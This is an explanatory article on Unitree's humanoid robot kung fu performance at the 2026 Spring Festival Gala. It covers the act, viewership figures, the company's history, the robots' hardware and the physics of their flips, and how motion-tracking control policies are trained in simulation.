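# Unitree's humanoid robot kung fu performance at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala

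## The broadcast, the company and the routine

On 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics performed kung fu with children at the Spring Festival Gala, the most-watched television show in China. The act was called WuBOT, after *wu*, the Chinese word for "martial". Two dozen small robots fought with staffs, swung nunchucks, vaulted over tables, and ran up a wall and flipped off it. A taller robot closed the act with a sword. Unitree billed it as the first fully autonomous martial arts performance by a group of humanoids.

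### The gala and its audience

The Spring Festival Gala is a live variety show of songs, dances and comedy sketches. China Media Group (CMG), the state conglomerate that includes the television network CCTV, produces it every Lunar New Year's Eve. It typically runs for four hours, according to The Space Review's *Gala time! The Chinese New Year narratives of the space program* (2026). Families have it on around the New Year's Eve dinner. Xiong notes in *The Kung Fu of Machines* that its detractors also watch, to have something to complain about. Writers usually compare it to the Super Bowl for foreign readers, as Reuters did in *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime*, published in The Standard.

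Published figures for the 2026 audience differ by a factor of about seventy because they count different things. CMG's international channel, CGTN (2026), reported the largest, an "all-media viewership" of 23.063 billion within China by eight the next morning. That is more than sixteen for every person in the country, so it must be a count of plays, in which one viewer can be counted many times. The same count was 16.8 billion a year earlier, according to CGTN's *CMG's 2025 Spring Festival Gala breaks records with 16.8 bln global views* (2025), so it rose by 37.3 percent.

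CGTN reported a much smaller figure for the live audience, an average of 325 million viewers and listeners at any one minute, with a peak above 400 million. The live broadcast also took 79.29 percent of the national television audience, its best share in 13 years. Coverage abroad tends to confuse these measures. In *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips*, Ngo (2026) repeated the 23 billion views, gave no number for live viewers, and misreported the best audience share in 13 years as the highest live audience in 13 years.

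China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) gives a third kind of figure, 677 million viewers by midnight, which presumably counts everyone who watched some part of the evening. China Daily's *Spring Festival Gala sees viewership rise nearly 13% to 679m* (2024) reported almost the same number two years earlier. If the two counts measure the same thing, the gala's audience has hardly changed since 2024, and the growth comes from people playing parts of it online more often. Robots suit that kind of viewing, and CGTN reported that content about AI and humanoid robots drew 20.99 percent of the total attention the gala received, a 5.4-fold increase on 2025. It did not explain how attention was measured. All these figures come from state media and cover the whole evening, not just the robots' few minutes.

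### Unitree's road to the stage

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou, in eastern China, in August 2016. He had built a small four-legged robot for his master's thesis at Shanghai University, and the company first became known for its robot dogs. According to *The King of Unitree*, a feature in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (Tang and Huang, 2026), Wang firmly opposed building humanoids until 2021 because he thought the technology could not handle such a complex machine and saw no practical use for one. When an investor later asked why he was making them, he said that orders had come in.

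The first of them, the H1, appeared in August 2023. The smaller G1 followed in 2024 at a starting price of 99,000 yuan (less than 15,000 dollars), very cheap for a humanoid. Unitree sold 412 humanoids in 2024 and 5,215 in 2025, according to figures Tang and Huang take from the company's prospectus. Even in 2025, it sold more than four times as many robot dogs as humanoids. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, six months after WuBOT.

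WuBOT was Unitree's third gala act. In 2021, for the Year of the Ox, 24 of its robot dogs performed in ox costumes beside the Hong Kong star Andy Lau. According to Tang and Huang, the public took little notice, though some investors did. In the 2025 act, YangBOT, 16 H1 humanoids danced the yangko, a folk dance, with handkerchiefs. That act made Unitree famous, as Fortune (2026) recalled when the company listed. In an interview late on gala night, which Cheng presents in *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, Wang said he felt that a second dance would not be much of a challenge, and martial arts offered harder movements.

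### WuBOT from the opening backflip to the sword

Wang counts 24 G1 robots among the cast. Each is about 1.3 metres tall, roughly the height of an eight-year-old. They performed with students from the Tagou Martial Arts School in Henan province. Xiong thinks the casting was clever because the robots do not look undersized next to children. Xiong's wife, watching at home, kept asking whether the robots were children in costume. According to Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), the director, Chi Yuhan, envisioned a "future martial arts academy" where robots and children train as fellow pupils. One student, eleven-year-old Fu, compared sparring with the robots to practising with senior students.

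The routine lasted about five minutes, judging by the clip CGTN (2026) ran with its report. Accounts agree on how it began and ended but are less precise about the order in between.

The routine opened with a group backflip. Xiong observes that the robots left the floor together but landed at slightly different moments, because each had turned a little differently in the air, and that they were back in step by the next move. The robots wore non-slip shoes on the glass stage.

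Much of what followed was fighting. Robots and students sparred with staffs, and the robots, which had new hands for the occasion, caught sticks and spun them. In one exchange, a child ran in from behind and had to dodge a downward chop from a robot's staff. In another, children dived over staffs that the robots held out. One robot dropped the tip of its staff further than another did. According to Xiong's post, which translates an analysis by a user of the Chinese forum Zhihu, this proves that the robot saw a child diving too low and made room. The footage cannot prove that, because hardware differences alone could put two staffs at different angles. Tang and Huang report that the same algorithm can give different results on two robots of the same make because the hardware varies from unit to unit.

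The robots also swung nunchucks and did front flips. Their unarmed moves included the horse stance, a low, wide squat that kung fu students learn early (TechNode, 2026); Liuhe Fist, a traditional style of boxing (International Business Times Australia, *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance*, 2026); and sweep kicks. Xiong examined one sweep kick frame by frame and found that the robot balanced on the tip of one foot and a supporting hand, as a person would, instead of faking the move by swivelling an ankle. The robots ran to new positions between sequences, whereas the 2025 robots had walked.

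The robots also vaulted over tables in a continuous run. They somersaulted two to three metres up off a custom-built launcher and landed on their feet. They did three backflips in a row off one leg, and they spun on their hands with their legs circling in the air, a breakdancing move called the airflare. (Xiong's highlight of the act, the "pommel horse" sequence, is apparently the same move.) In the wall run, a robot sprinted at a wall, took two steps up it and flipped off backwards. Newser's *China's Latest Robots Are 'Terrifyingly Nimble'* places this about three and a quarter minutes into the video.

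The second half also included drunken boxing, a style in which the fighter lurches and topples as if drunk. During a mock duel, a robot collapsed. According to Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026), it lay sprawled on the floor until the children came close, then sprang up with a kip-up, a gymnastic move from lying on the back to standing in one snap of the legs.

The performance ended with a single H2, Unitree's adult-sized humanoid, in a role that Unitree Robotics' press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) calls "Sword Grandmaster". After a slow, controlled sword routine, the robot took a young performer by the hand, and the two stepped forward and gave the fist-and-palm salute that martial artists use to greet each other. Xiong noticed that the robot's free hand stayed flat and open throughout, and suspected it was a fixed attachment without moving fingers.

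Another H2 appeared that evening in Yiwu, a city in Zhejiang province and one of the gala's several sub-venues. CCTV+'s *CMG stages annual Spring Festival Gala as China celebrates Year of Horse* (2026) lists footage from the sub-venues alongside footage from the main stage in Beijing. The robot wore heavy armour and carried a golden cudgel as the Monkey King, the hero of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Unitree's robot dogs served as the cloud he travels on, carrying the H2 through the streets.

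### The claimed firsts, and the numbers that differ

Unitree's press release claims the following as world firsts:

- continuous freestyle parkour over tables;
- a launched aerial flip, with a maximum height of more than 3 metres;
- continuous flips on a single leg;
- a backflip off a wall after two steps up it;
- an airflare of seven and a half rotations;
- high-speed movement of a whole group of robots, at up to 4 metres per second;
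- a fully autonomous martial arts performance by a group of humanoids "(with quick cluster movement)".

CGTN reported the five acrobatic items as fact, while Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) attributed its list to Unitree. Neither named anyone outside the company who had checked the claims. The claims could still be true, and viewers could see that the robots did these things. It is harder to establish that no robot had done them before, though the narrow wording helps. Because of the qualification in brackets at the end of the last item, for example, an earlier group of robots could have performed kung fu on its own at walking pace without making the claim false.

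A robot reached the reported height of more than 3 metres after a launcher threw it, so the figure doesn't show how high a G1 can jump. It is also at the top of the reported range. Wang told CCTV the height was two to three metres, and Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) reports that the flip only approached 3 metres.

Reports also disagree about how many robots took part. Wang gave the number as 24 G1s. ICCSD's *Behind the Viral Human-Robot Martial Arts Performance* (2026), a compilation from Chinese state media, lists 26 robots and more than 80 students, while Reuters reported "over a dozen" Unitree humanoids. The first two figures may not conflict, since 24 G1s, the H2 with the sword and the H2 in Yiwu would make 26, but ICCSD does not break its number down. Wang is the best source for the number of G1s because he was in charge of the machines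 and had come straight from the show.

Unitree and Wang give the robots' maximum speed as 4 metres per second, about 14 kilometres an hour, which is a good running pace for a person. International Business Times Australia gives 3 metres per second without citing a source. Wang said the robots can run along any path at up to 4 metres per second. That describes their capability, and the fastest run on the night may well have been slower.

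### Three months of preparation

Work on the act began in November 2025. One employee told Tang and Huang that Unitree had not planned to appear, having been on the show the year before, but that management changed its mind for reasons the employee never learned. Nearly 50 engineers then spent more than two months on site, working hours that the employee described as living on American time. Space at the gala venue was tight. Unitree kept more than 20 robots there for rehearsals and tested its algorithms on a similar number in Daxing, a district in southern Beijing. Wang came to the site whenever he was free and checked every machine himself.

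Unitree and the gala's directors first reviewed martial arts techniques from around the world and chose a few dozen. Wang said this selection, the storyline and the fine-tuning took the most time.

The robot's movements are directed by a control policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Engineers commonly train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries movements, scores higher the closer it gets to the one they want, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Nearly every early try ends in a fall, so training takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot, the floor and the laws of motion, where falls break nothing and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. Wang told CCTV that the team ran hundreds of millions of simulated trials for the flip off the launcher before making final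 adjustments on real robots.

The robots used lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with laser light, to work out where they were on the stage. Teleoperation is remote control of a robot by a person, for example with a joystick or a suit whose movements the robot copies. When Unitree calls the act autonomous, it claims at least that nobody was teleoperating the robots, although people had set the choreography beforehand.

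The robot that ran up the wall could at first take only one step, and the engineers worked for a long time to add a second step and a higher jump. The somersaults alone went through more than 300 versions, according to ICCSD. The moves then had to fit the music, the children and a stage whose surface kept changing. Lian Yingying, a member of the Unitree team, said they sometimes adjusted a movement by a tenth of a second.

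Many viewers saw one robot fall, although International Business Times Australia wrote that not a single robot faltered. When an interviewer asked Wang whether the fall was an accident, he said it was part of the story, because the act needed some humour and drunken boxing is all about seeming to fall. Chi, the director, also said that the team had scripted it. Both would have had reason to say so even if it was an accident, but the staging supports them. The robot falls during the drunken boxing, the only passage where a fall fits, and the children close in just as it gets up.

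A scripted fall is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the robot lands in a position it has practised getting up from. After a real accident, it may lie twisted or on top of the staff it was carrying. Reuters took the drunken boxing as a sign of progress in "fault recovery", a robot's ability to get up after it has fallen. According to Chi, the idea for the drunken passage came from rehearsal footage of a robot accidentally falling over.

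## The robots' bodies and the physics of the flips

The G1s did all the acrobatics in WuBOT, while the H2 closed the act with a slow sword routine. The differences between their bodies partly explain this casting. The table shows the specifications Unitree publishes for each robot. Robotics & Automation News (2025) covered the H2's release in October 2025. Torque is twisting force, measured in newton metres (N·m). Holding a one-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre lever takes about 10 N·m.

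| | G1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.32 m | 1.82 m |
| Mass with battery | about 35 kg | about 70 kg |
| Joints | 23 (up to 43 in the EDU version) | 31 |
| Peak torque, strongest leg joint | 90 N·m (EDU: 120 N·m) | 360 N·m |
| Thigh plus shin | 0.60 m | 1.05 m |
| Battery life | about 2 hours | about 3 hours |
| Price before tax and shipping | from $13,500 | on request |

The EDU version of the G1 is for researchers and developers, and Unitree gives no list price for it. A wiki page at MIT records a quote of 60,000 dollars for one bought in December 2025, more than four times the basic model's price of 13,500 dollars. The gala G1s were probably closer to the EDU version, because they had hands with working fingers, which the basic model lacks. Robots Asia's reseller page, *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot (Coming Soon)*, lists the H2 at about 29,900 dollars in China and 40,900 abroad.

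The H2 is 1.4 times as tall as the G1 and twice as heavy, so lifting it to a given height takes twice the energy. It is also nearly four times as hard to turn head over heels, because a body's resistance to rotation grows with its mass and with the square of its length. Its strongest leg joint has three times the torque of the EDU G1's. Judging by these figures, its legs make up for the extra weight but not quite for the extra resistance to rotation.

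Size matters more when a robot falls. A G1 that topples from standing hits the floor with roughly 190 joules of energy, and an H2 with about 550. (One joule lifts a 100-gram apple by about a metre.) Engineers who expect many falls before a robot lands a new flip would therefore rather use the smaller one.

### How a joint works, and what a landing does to it

郑 (2026) reports in the China Securities Journal article *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* that Unitree was early to use electric motors in high-performance robots and keeps its costs down by developing the core parts itself. In each joint, a motor spins a shaft quickly but with little torque. A reducer, or gearbox, converts many turns of that shaft into one slower, stronger turn of the limb. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and the electronics use the reading to set the motor's current. The further the joint is from the target angle set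 by the control policy, the more torque the motor applies.

Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) explain in *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* that a higher gear ratio gives more torque from a compact motor but makes the joint more sluggish. The motor's spinning part, the rotor, resists changes in speed, and the gearbox multiplies that resistance at the joint by the square of the gear ratio.

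The G1 has both kinds of gearing. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of extreme movements on the G1 that Wang Xingxing co-wrote, lists what appears to be the same motor with two gear ratios. At 14.3 to 1, it delivers up to 71 N·m and turns the joint at up to 35.5 radians per second, or between five and six full turns per second. At 22.5 to 1, the ratio used in the knees, it delivers 111 N·m, but its top speed drops to 22.7 radians per second. The higher ratio multiplies the torque by about 1.6, divides the top speed by the same factor, and multiplies the rotor's resistance to the limb's movement by about 2.5.

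A jump needs high torque and high speed at the same time. In simulations of the G1 by Huang and colleagues, the hips and knees reached 139 N·m and 20.1 radians per second during a jump, compared with 103 N·m and 16.6 radians per second in fast walking. The jump torque exceeds even the 120 N·m that Unitree states for the EDU version. The real motor also loses torque at high speeds. In the *OmniXtreme* figures, the knee has full torque only up to 14.5 radians per second, and the torque then drops steadily to zero at top speed.

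When the robot lands, energy flows back from its legs into its electronics. The falling body bends the knee while the motor resists, so the motor acts as a generator. If the surge of current is too large, it triggers a protection circuit. Wang and colleagues had few failures on real robots, and found that most happened this way, when hard landings tripped the limits for motor current or power or made the battery voltage drop too low. The same movements worked in simulation, so the robots had not failed for lack of balance.

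In a one-legged flip, one leg has to supply the push that two would otherwise share, so its motors need about twice the torque and therefore about twice the current. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so each motor's windings produce about four times as much heat. In WuBOT's run of three one-legged flips, the leg that had just absorbed one landing had to push off immediately for the next flip.

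### Changes to the G1 for the gala

*宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术* (勃潺, 2026), a short notice on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists new hands, a new lidar and a new power system among the G1's equipment for the show. The standard lidar is a Livox Mid-360, according to Unitree's G1 brochure (2025), but the gala robots carried a 128-line lidar in the head. Each line is a laser beam that sweeps the surroundings at its own height, so 128 of them give a dense outline of the stage.

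The hands had to hold a weapon firmly and then swap it for another. Unitree Robotics says it developed new hands in-house for "rapid switching and stable gripping" of the props. Xiong points out that the 2025 robots had their handkerchiefs attached, while the 2026 robots gripped their staffs and nunchucks. The small robots kept their fists closed throughout the act, so it was hard at first to rule out simple clamps. A training video that Unitree released later showed jointed fingers.

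A staff is also a long lever. A light tap of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, puts 10 N·m of torque on the wrist if it lands one metre from the grip. The wrist motors in the *OmniXtreme* study can produce only 4.8 N·m. A second hand on the staff helps, but the tap would still overpower a robot that tried to hold its wrist rigid. According to CGTN, the robots used "compliant control", which lets the joints give way under an outside push while the fingers keep their hold.

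Huanqiu identifies the power system as version 2.0 of a "whole-body energy" management system of hardware and software, but doesn't explain what it does. This is a guess based on the failures described in *OmniXtreme*, but the system probably keeps current and battery voltage within limits when many motors surge at once.

### The launched flip in numbers

According to Geopolitechs, Wang Xingxing compared the launcher to equipment people use for extreme stunts.

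Once the robot is in the air, its centre of mass (its balance point) moves like a thrown ball. To rise by a height h, it must leave the ground with an upward speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The flight time is twice that speed divided by g, and the energy needed is the robot's mass times g times h.

| Rise of the centre of mass | Take-off speed | Time in the air | Energy for 35 kg |
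|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 5.4 m/s | 1.1 s | 515 J |
| 2 m | 6.3 m/s | 1.3 s | 690 J |
| 3 m | 7.7 m/s | 1.6 s | 1,030 J |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the robot goes straight up, that its centre of mass is as high at landing as at take-off, and that the new hands and lidar add little to its weight. They don't include air resistance, which is tiny at these speeds, or the energy of the spin, which is about 60 J for one turn with the body straight.

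The battery holds about two thousand times 690 J, so the difficulty is speed, not energy. If the thigh and shin are each 0.3 metres long and the knee is bent at a right angle, a knee turning at its top speed of 22.7 radians per second lifts the hips at about 4.8 metres per second, and more slowly as the leg straightens. A motor also produces no torque at its top speed. So by the *OmniXtreme* figures, a G1 could not reach 6.3 metres per second with its legs alone.

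An earlier jump gives a rough idea of how much energy the legs can contribute. Top 3D Shop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics*, another reseller's page, reports that a G1 set a record with a long jump of 1.4 metres, slightly more than its own height. At the most efficient angle, a jump of that length takes about 240 J. If the legs supplied the same energy on the launcher, the launcher supplied about 450 of the 690 J, or two thirds.

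Not all of that need have come from a powered device. A gymnast's springboard has no motor and returns energy from the run-up. A G1 running at 4 metres per second, the top speed Unitree claims for the show, carries 280 J. Added to the 240 J from its legs, that makes 520, enough for a rise of about one and a half metres. A rise of two metres or more would seem to require a launcher with its own motor or a spring loaded in advance. (Unitree has since built legs that can do more. In August 2026, Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reported that a new humanoid had jumped two metres straight from the ground.)

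Unitree didn't specify in its press release what "over 3 metres" measured. The figure most naturally refers to the highest point that any part of the robot reached above the stage. A standing G1 has its centre of mass roughly 0.7 metres up. If its head or feet passed three metres with the centre of mass half a metre below them, the centre of mass had risen by about 1.8 metres, or less if the launcher stood above the stage. That roughly fits Wang's "two to three metres". A rise of three metres would have put the centre of mass at 3.7 metres. Full-speed footage could settle the matter by showing the flight time, because the rise is g times the square of the flight time, divided by eight.

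The launcher could not control the robot after take-off. In the air, a robot has nothing to push against, so its angular momentum is fixed. It can turn faster by tucking in its limbs or slower by stretching them out. One turn in 1.3 seconds is about 280 degrees per second. If the launch is 5 percent too fast, the robot stays up slightly longer and turns 18 degrees too far, unless it adjusts its tuck. It comes down at 6.3 metres per second. At that speed, a controller that updates 50 times a second, like the one in *OmniXtreme*, updates once every 12 centimetres.

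If the robot's legs fold by 0.3 metres as it lands, the floor pushes up with nearly eight times its weight for about a tenth of a second. At first contact, the fall would force a knee bent at a right angle to turn at about 30 radians per second, much too fast for the motor to brake it under control. The gears, frame, shoes and floor would have to absorb much of the shock. The robots still landed on their feet, which is another reason to suspect that the true rise was less than two metres or that the landing surface was softer than it looked.

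### The wall flip and the airflare

For the flip off the wall, the run-up supplies some of the energy that a launcher would. A G1 running at 4 metres per second has 280 J of kinetic energy, enough to lift it about 0.8 metres if none were lost, though Unitree has not published the speed of the wall run. Grip is the main difficulty, because a foot on a wall can push the body upwards only through friction, which lasts only while the foot presses into the wall. Each step uses up some of the robot's speed towards the wall, and once that is gone, the foot slides. This helps to explain why the engineers took so long to get from one step to two, since the first step has to gain height and still leave enough forward speed for the second. The upward friction on the foot also acts in front of the body, so it tips the robot backwards and starts the flip.

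The airflare moves the load to the arms, which are much weaker than the legs. Unitree rates a G1's arm for a load of two to three kilograms, but the arms held up a 35-kilogram body. They can do this because a straight arm carries weight through its frame and bearings, as a table leg does, and needs little torque from the motors. In *OmniXtreme*, the shoulder and elbow motors produce at most 24.8 N·m, so one arm can hold the whole robot only while the robot's centre of mass stays within about seven centimetres horizontally of the joint.

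Seven and a half turns require about fifteen changes of hand, and at each one the robot must catch itself within that narrow margin. Its joints do give it one advantage over a breakdancer, since Xiong noticed that the robots propped themselves on wrists turned in a way a human wrist can't manage.

### The danger of standing near a large humanoid

The same strength is a hazard to people nearby. An H2 that falls over releases about 550 J, compared with 690 J in the launched flip, and could land on someone standing beside it. At peak torque, its knee can push the foot outwards with a force about equal to the robot's weight, not including the effect of the foot's speed in a kick.

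On its specification pages for both robots, Unitree tells users to keep a "sufficient safe distance" but gives no figure. Wang Xingxing advises staying two to three metres away from large humanoids, but at the gala a child stood close enough to an H2 to hold its hand. Even two metres leaves little margin, because an H2 that falls flat covers 1.8 metres of floor, and more with an arm stretched out.

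## How the robots learned the martial arts moves

A backflip requires strong motors that push at the right moment. The control policy sets the timing, and engineers now mostly train policies for acrobatics by motion tracking. They record a movement, then train the policy in simulation until it can reproduce the recording on the robot's body without falling over. Unitree has described its training for the gala only in outline, but several research groups have published detailed accounts of how they trained the G1.

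In an older approach, engineers wrote a separate scoring rule for each skill. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SONIC*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, that a rule for walking forward helps little with dancing or getting up from the floor. A recording of a movement contains the right pose for every instant, so engineers can use the same rule for a punch, a sweep kick and a cartwheel, one that scores the robot on how closely it follows the recording.

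### Fitting a person's movement to the robot

Most recordings come from motion capture, in which cameras or worn sensors track a performer's limbs many times a second. Much of the G1 work uses LAFAN1, a public collection of 40 recordings, each several minutes long, of people dancing, fighting, jumping and falling over. Unitree converted LAFAN1 to fit its robots, and *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used that version for training. So Unitree can do this conversion itself, whatever recordings it used for the gala.

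Engineers call the conversion retargeting. Software searches for joint angles that put the robot's hands, feet and trunk where the performer's were, scaled to the robot's size. The G1 is much shorter than most performers and bends at three waist joints, while a person bends along the whole spine. If its joints copied a tall performer's angles, its feet might hover over the floor or sink into it.

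Shrinking a recorded human flip to the robot's size makes its timing wrong, because gravity stays the same. Suppose a performer 1.75 metres tall jumps half a metre and stays in the air for 0.64 seconds. Scaled to the G1's height, the jump is 38 centimetres high and would last only 0.55 seconds under real gravity. If the recording keeps its original timing, it shows the robot falling too slowly. Either someone corrects the reference motion, or the control policy has to depart from it in mid-air.

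Video is cheaper than motion capture, and it can capture athletes outside the studio, but it adds errors of its own. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, filtered out movements that broke the laws of physics, then corrected and retargeted the rest. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, wanted to keep the jumps that such filters throw away. They started from 197 training videos of national-level martial artists and cut them into 1,726 clips. The software that estimated body positions from the footage made the athletes float during jumps and pushed their feet through the floor on landing. Lei and colleagues repaired the descent by giving the pelvis the path of a falling body:

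P(t) = P(t_M) − ½g(t − t_M)²

Here P(t) is the height of the pelvis at time t, t_M is the time when the jump peaks, and g is the acceleration of gravity. A person still has to sort out the ambiguous landings.

### Two and a half years of practice in 25 hours

Once engineers have a reference, they can start the simulated practice. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, ran 8,192 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card. Training took about 25 hours and totaled roughly 3.9 billion steps, equivalent to about two and a half years of practice at 50 steps per second.

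By this measure, the hundreds of millions of simulated trials that Wang Xingxing reported for the flip off the launcher were not unusual. If each trial lasted two seconds in simulated time, the same card could run 300 million of them in about eight days.

At each step, the policy receives measurements of the robot's own body, known as proprioception, which include the angles and speeds of its joints, how fast its pelvis is turning, and the direction of gravity. It also receives its own previous output and the pose and joint speeds of the reference motion at that moment. These inputs contain no information about surrounding objects or people, such as a wall, a table or a child with a staff. A policy of this kind can therefore vault a table only if the robot reaches the right spot at the right moment, which depends on localization, the robot's running estimate of where it is.

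Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested which inputs matter by removing them one at a time. Removing the previous ten time steps, which cover a fifth of a second, raised the errors in the pelvis's position and orientation by 38 to 50 percent. Those steps probably contain clues to how well the floor grips and how fast the robot is moving over the ground, neither of which it can measure directly. Removing the reference's joint speeds and leaving only its joint angles raised every error by 7 to 15 percent.

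During training, a second network, the critic, predicts how many points the policy will go on to score. The training algorithm uses this prediction to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic can use information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction under each foot, because engineers don't install the critic on the robot.

Training also depends on where in the movement each attempt starts. If every attempt began with the opening steps, the robot would get little practice at a cartwheel two minutes into a dance. Liao and colleagues divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more attempts shortly before the places where the robot kept failing. The policy could then complete one dance after 8,000 rounds of training, whereas without this change it still failed at the cartwheel after 30,000.

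Lei and colleagues report that the same method works badly with video, because the robot fails most often in mid-air poses that are impossible for it, and starting more attempts from those poses doesn't help. They instead favoured starting points where the body moves slowly, such as before take-off and after landing.

### How the reward scores a kick

A typical formula for the points at each step is:

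r = exp(−e²/σ²)

Here r is the reward, exp is the exponential function, e is the error (the robot's distance from the reference), and σ (sigma) is a tolerance the engineers choose. If the reward covers several body parts, e² is the average of their squared errors. A perfect match earns 1 point, an error of σ earns 0.37, and an error of twice σ earns 0.02.

The table shows a worked example for one moment of an imaginary kick. It uses four of the eight tracking terms in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's reward, with their tolerances and weights, but the errors are made up. Angles are in radians (rad), and 0.1 rad is about 6 degrees.

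| What the reward compares | Error e | Tolerance σ | exp(−e²/σ²) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of body parts | 0.10 m | 0.3 m | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Orientations of body parts | 0.20 rad | 0.4 rad | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Joint angles | 0.15 rad | 0.3 rad | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Joint speeds | 2.0 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The robot earns about 2.6 of a possible 3.5 points. Its pose is nearly right, but it loses most of the points for joint speed, perhaps because the leg is swinging too slowly.

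The tolerance has to suit the policy's current skill. With σ at 30 centimetres, cutting a position error from 30 to 20 centimetres earns an extra 0.27 points, but cutting it from 60 to 50 earns only 0.04. A policy that is still far from the reference therefore gets almost no reward for improving. A wider tolerance would help at that stage, but would later give nearly full reward for inaccurate movements. Xie and colleagues therefore adjust the tolerance during training according to the current error. In their tests, each fixed tolerance worked well for some movements but not others, while the adjustable one came close to the best result on all of them.

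Lei and colleagues vary the strictness differently. They stop an attempt when the robot strays too far from the reference, and they start with loose limits so that the policy can learn to get off the ground. On a 360-degree side flip, a policy trained with strict limits from the start never scored above 7.8. One trained with loose limits first and strict ones later reached 54.6.

Engineers also deduct points for things that would damage a real robot or make it shake, such as jerky commands and joints pushed to their limits. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman deduct points when the vertical force on the feet exceeds 300 newtons, which is less than a G1's weight. They would deduct about 1.2 points per step for a landing at nearly eight times the robot's weight, like the one estimated above for the launched flip. Their reward suits everyday movement, and anyone training a robot for acrobatics would probably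 have to relax this deduction.

### From a target angle to a torque

The torque in a joint depends on how far the joint is from the policy's target angle, and also on how fast it is turning:

τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·q̇

Here τ (tau) is the torque, q* is the target angle, q is the joint's actual angle, and q̇ is how fast the joint is turning. Kp is the stiffness, which pulls the joint towards the target like a spring. Kd is the damping, which resists fast movement.

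Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use a stiffness of 99 N·m per radian and a damping of 6.3 for the knee. If the target is 0.5 radians ahead of the knee and the knee is already turning towards it at 3 radians per second, the spring contributes 49.5 N·m and the damping subtracts 18.9, leaving a torque of about 31 N·m.

The knee needs torque to hold the robot in a crouch, even when the joint is still. To get 50 N·m, the policy must keep the target about half a radian, or 29 degrees, beyond the knee's actual position. The joint will never reach that target. The policy uses it to produce torque, and learns through practice how far ahead to place it.

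Stiffer joints stay closer to their targets, but they also amplify sensor noise and absorb less shock when a foot hits the floor. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared two stiffness settings on a real G1 performing the same crouch. The stiffer setting raised peak torque from 54.5 to 75.2 N·m and made the ankles wobble more, while average torque hardly changed.

The softer setting follows a recipe from Liao and colleagues:

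Kp = I·ω² and Kd = 2ζ·I·ω

The inertia I is the motor's resistance to changes in speed, as it acts at the joint after gearing. The natural frequency ω (omega) sets how quickly the joint responds, and here it corresponds to ten swings per second. The damping ratio ζ (zeta) is 2, twice what a joint needs to settle without overshooting. Liao and colleagues chose the extra damping because the formula leaves out the weight of the limb.

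### Moving the policy to a real robot

A policy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot because the simulated physics differs slightly from the real world. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. A real floor may grip less than the simulated one, a joint may sit slightly off its calibrated angle, and commands take a few milliseconds to reach the motors.

The main remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulated physics so that the policy has to work on many slightly different robots and floors. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman vary the friction under the feet by a factor of four, move the torso's centre of mass by up to five centimetres, add noise to the sensor readings, and shove the robot every one to three seconds. Lei and colleagues also vary the robot's mass and increase gravity by up to 44 percent, so a robot that can jump in those simulations has some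 strength to spare under normal gravity.

Too much variation in training makes a policy's movements cautious and less faithful. Liao and colleagues therefore disturb the robot during training but vary only three physical properties, and they put more effort into modelling the robot accurately. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues run the policy on a real robot, measure how its movements differ from the simulation, and train a correction. Their method needs new real-world data for each movement.

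In *OmniXtreme*, Wang and colleagues found that different moves needed different fixes. Their policy was unreliable at flips until they added the motors' real torque limits to the simulation. Breakdancing, with its quick changes of hand and foot contact, became stable only after they also widened the randomization. For acrobatics with hard landings, they also had to penalize violent braking in the knees, which triggered the electrical protection described earlier.

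The remaining gap between simulation and the real robot is largest at the feet. Luo and colleagues measured how far the robot's body parts were from their reference positions, relative to the pelvis. The overall error was 25.7 millimetres on the real G1 and 22.3 in simulation, and for the feet alone it was 53.7 and 29.0. A five-centimetre error hardly shows in a punch, but running up a wall requires more precise foot placement.

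### One policy per move, or one for all of them

The starting point was two papers from 2025, *KungfuBot* (Xie and colleagues) and *BeyondMimic* (Liao and colleagues). *KungfuBot* trained a separate policy for each short movement. *BeyondMimic* trained one for each recording, which could contain many movements and last about three minutes. A specialist policy can devote all its capacity to one routine, but someone has to get the robot safely from one policy to the next. For example, Liao and colleagues switched the controller by hand to make the robot repeat a footballer's goal celebration five times in a row.

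A single policy for every movement would remove the switching, but it is harder to train. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) attributes this to the different demands of each movement. A correction that improves a kick may spoil a slow balance, and the policy can learn a cautious average of the two. When Wang and colleagues kept adding extreme movements to a single policy's training, its performance on the first ten movements got steadily worse and then collapsed.

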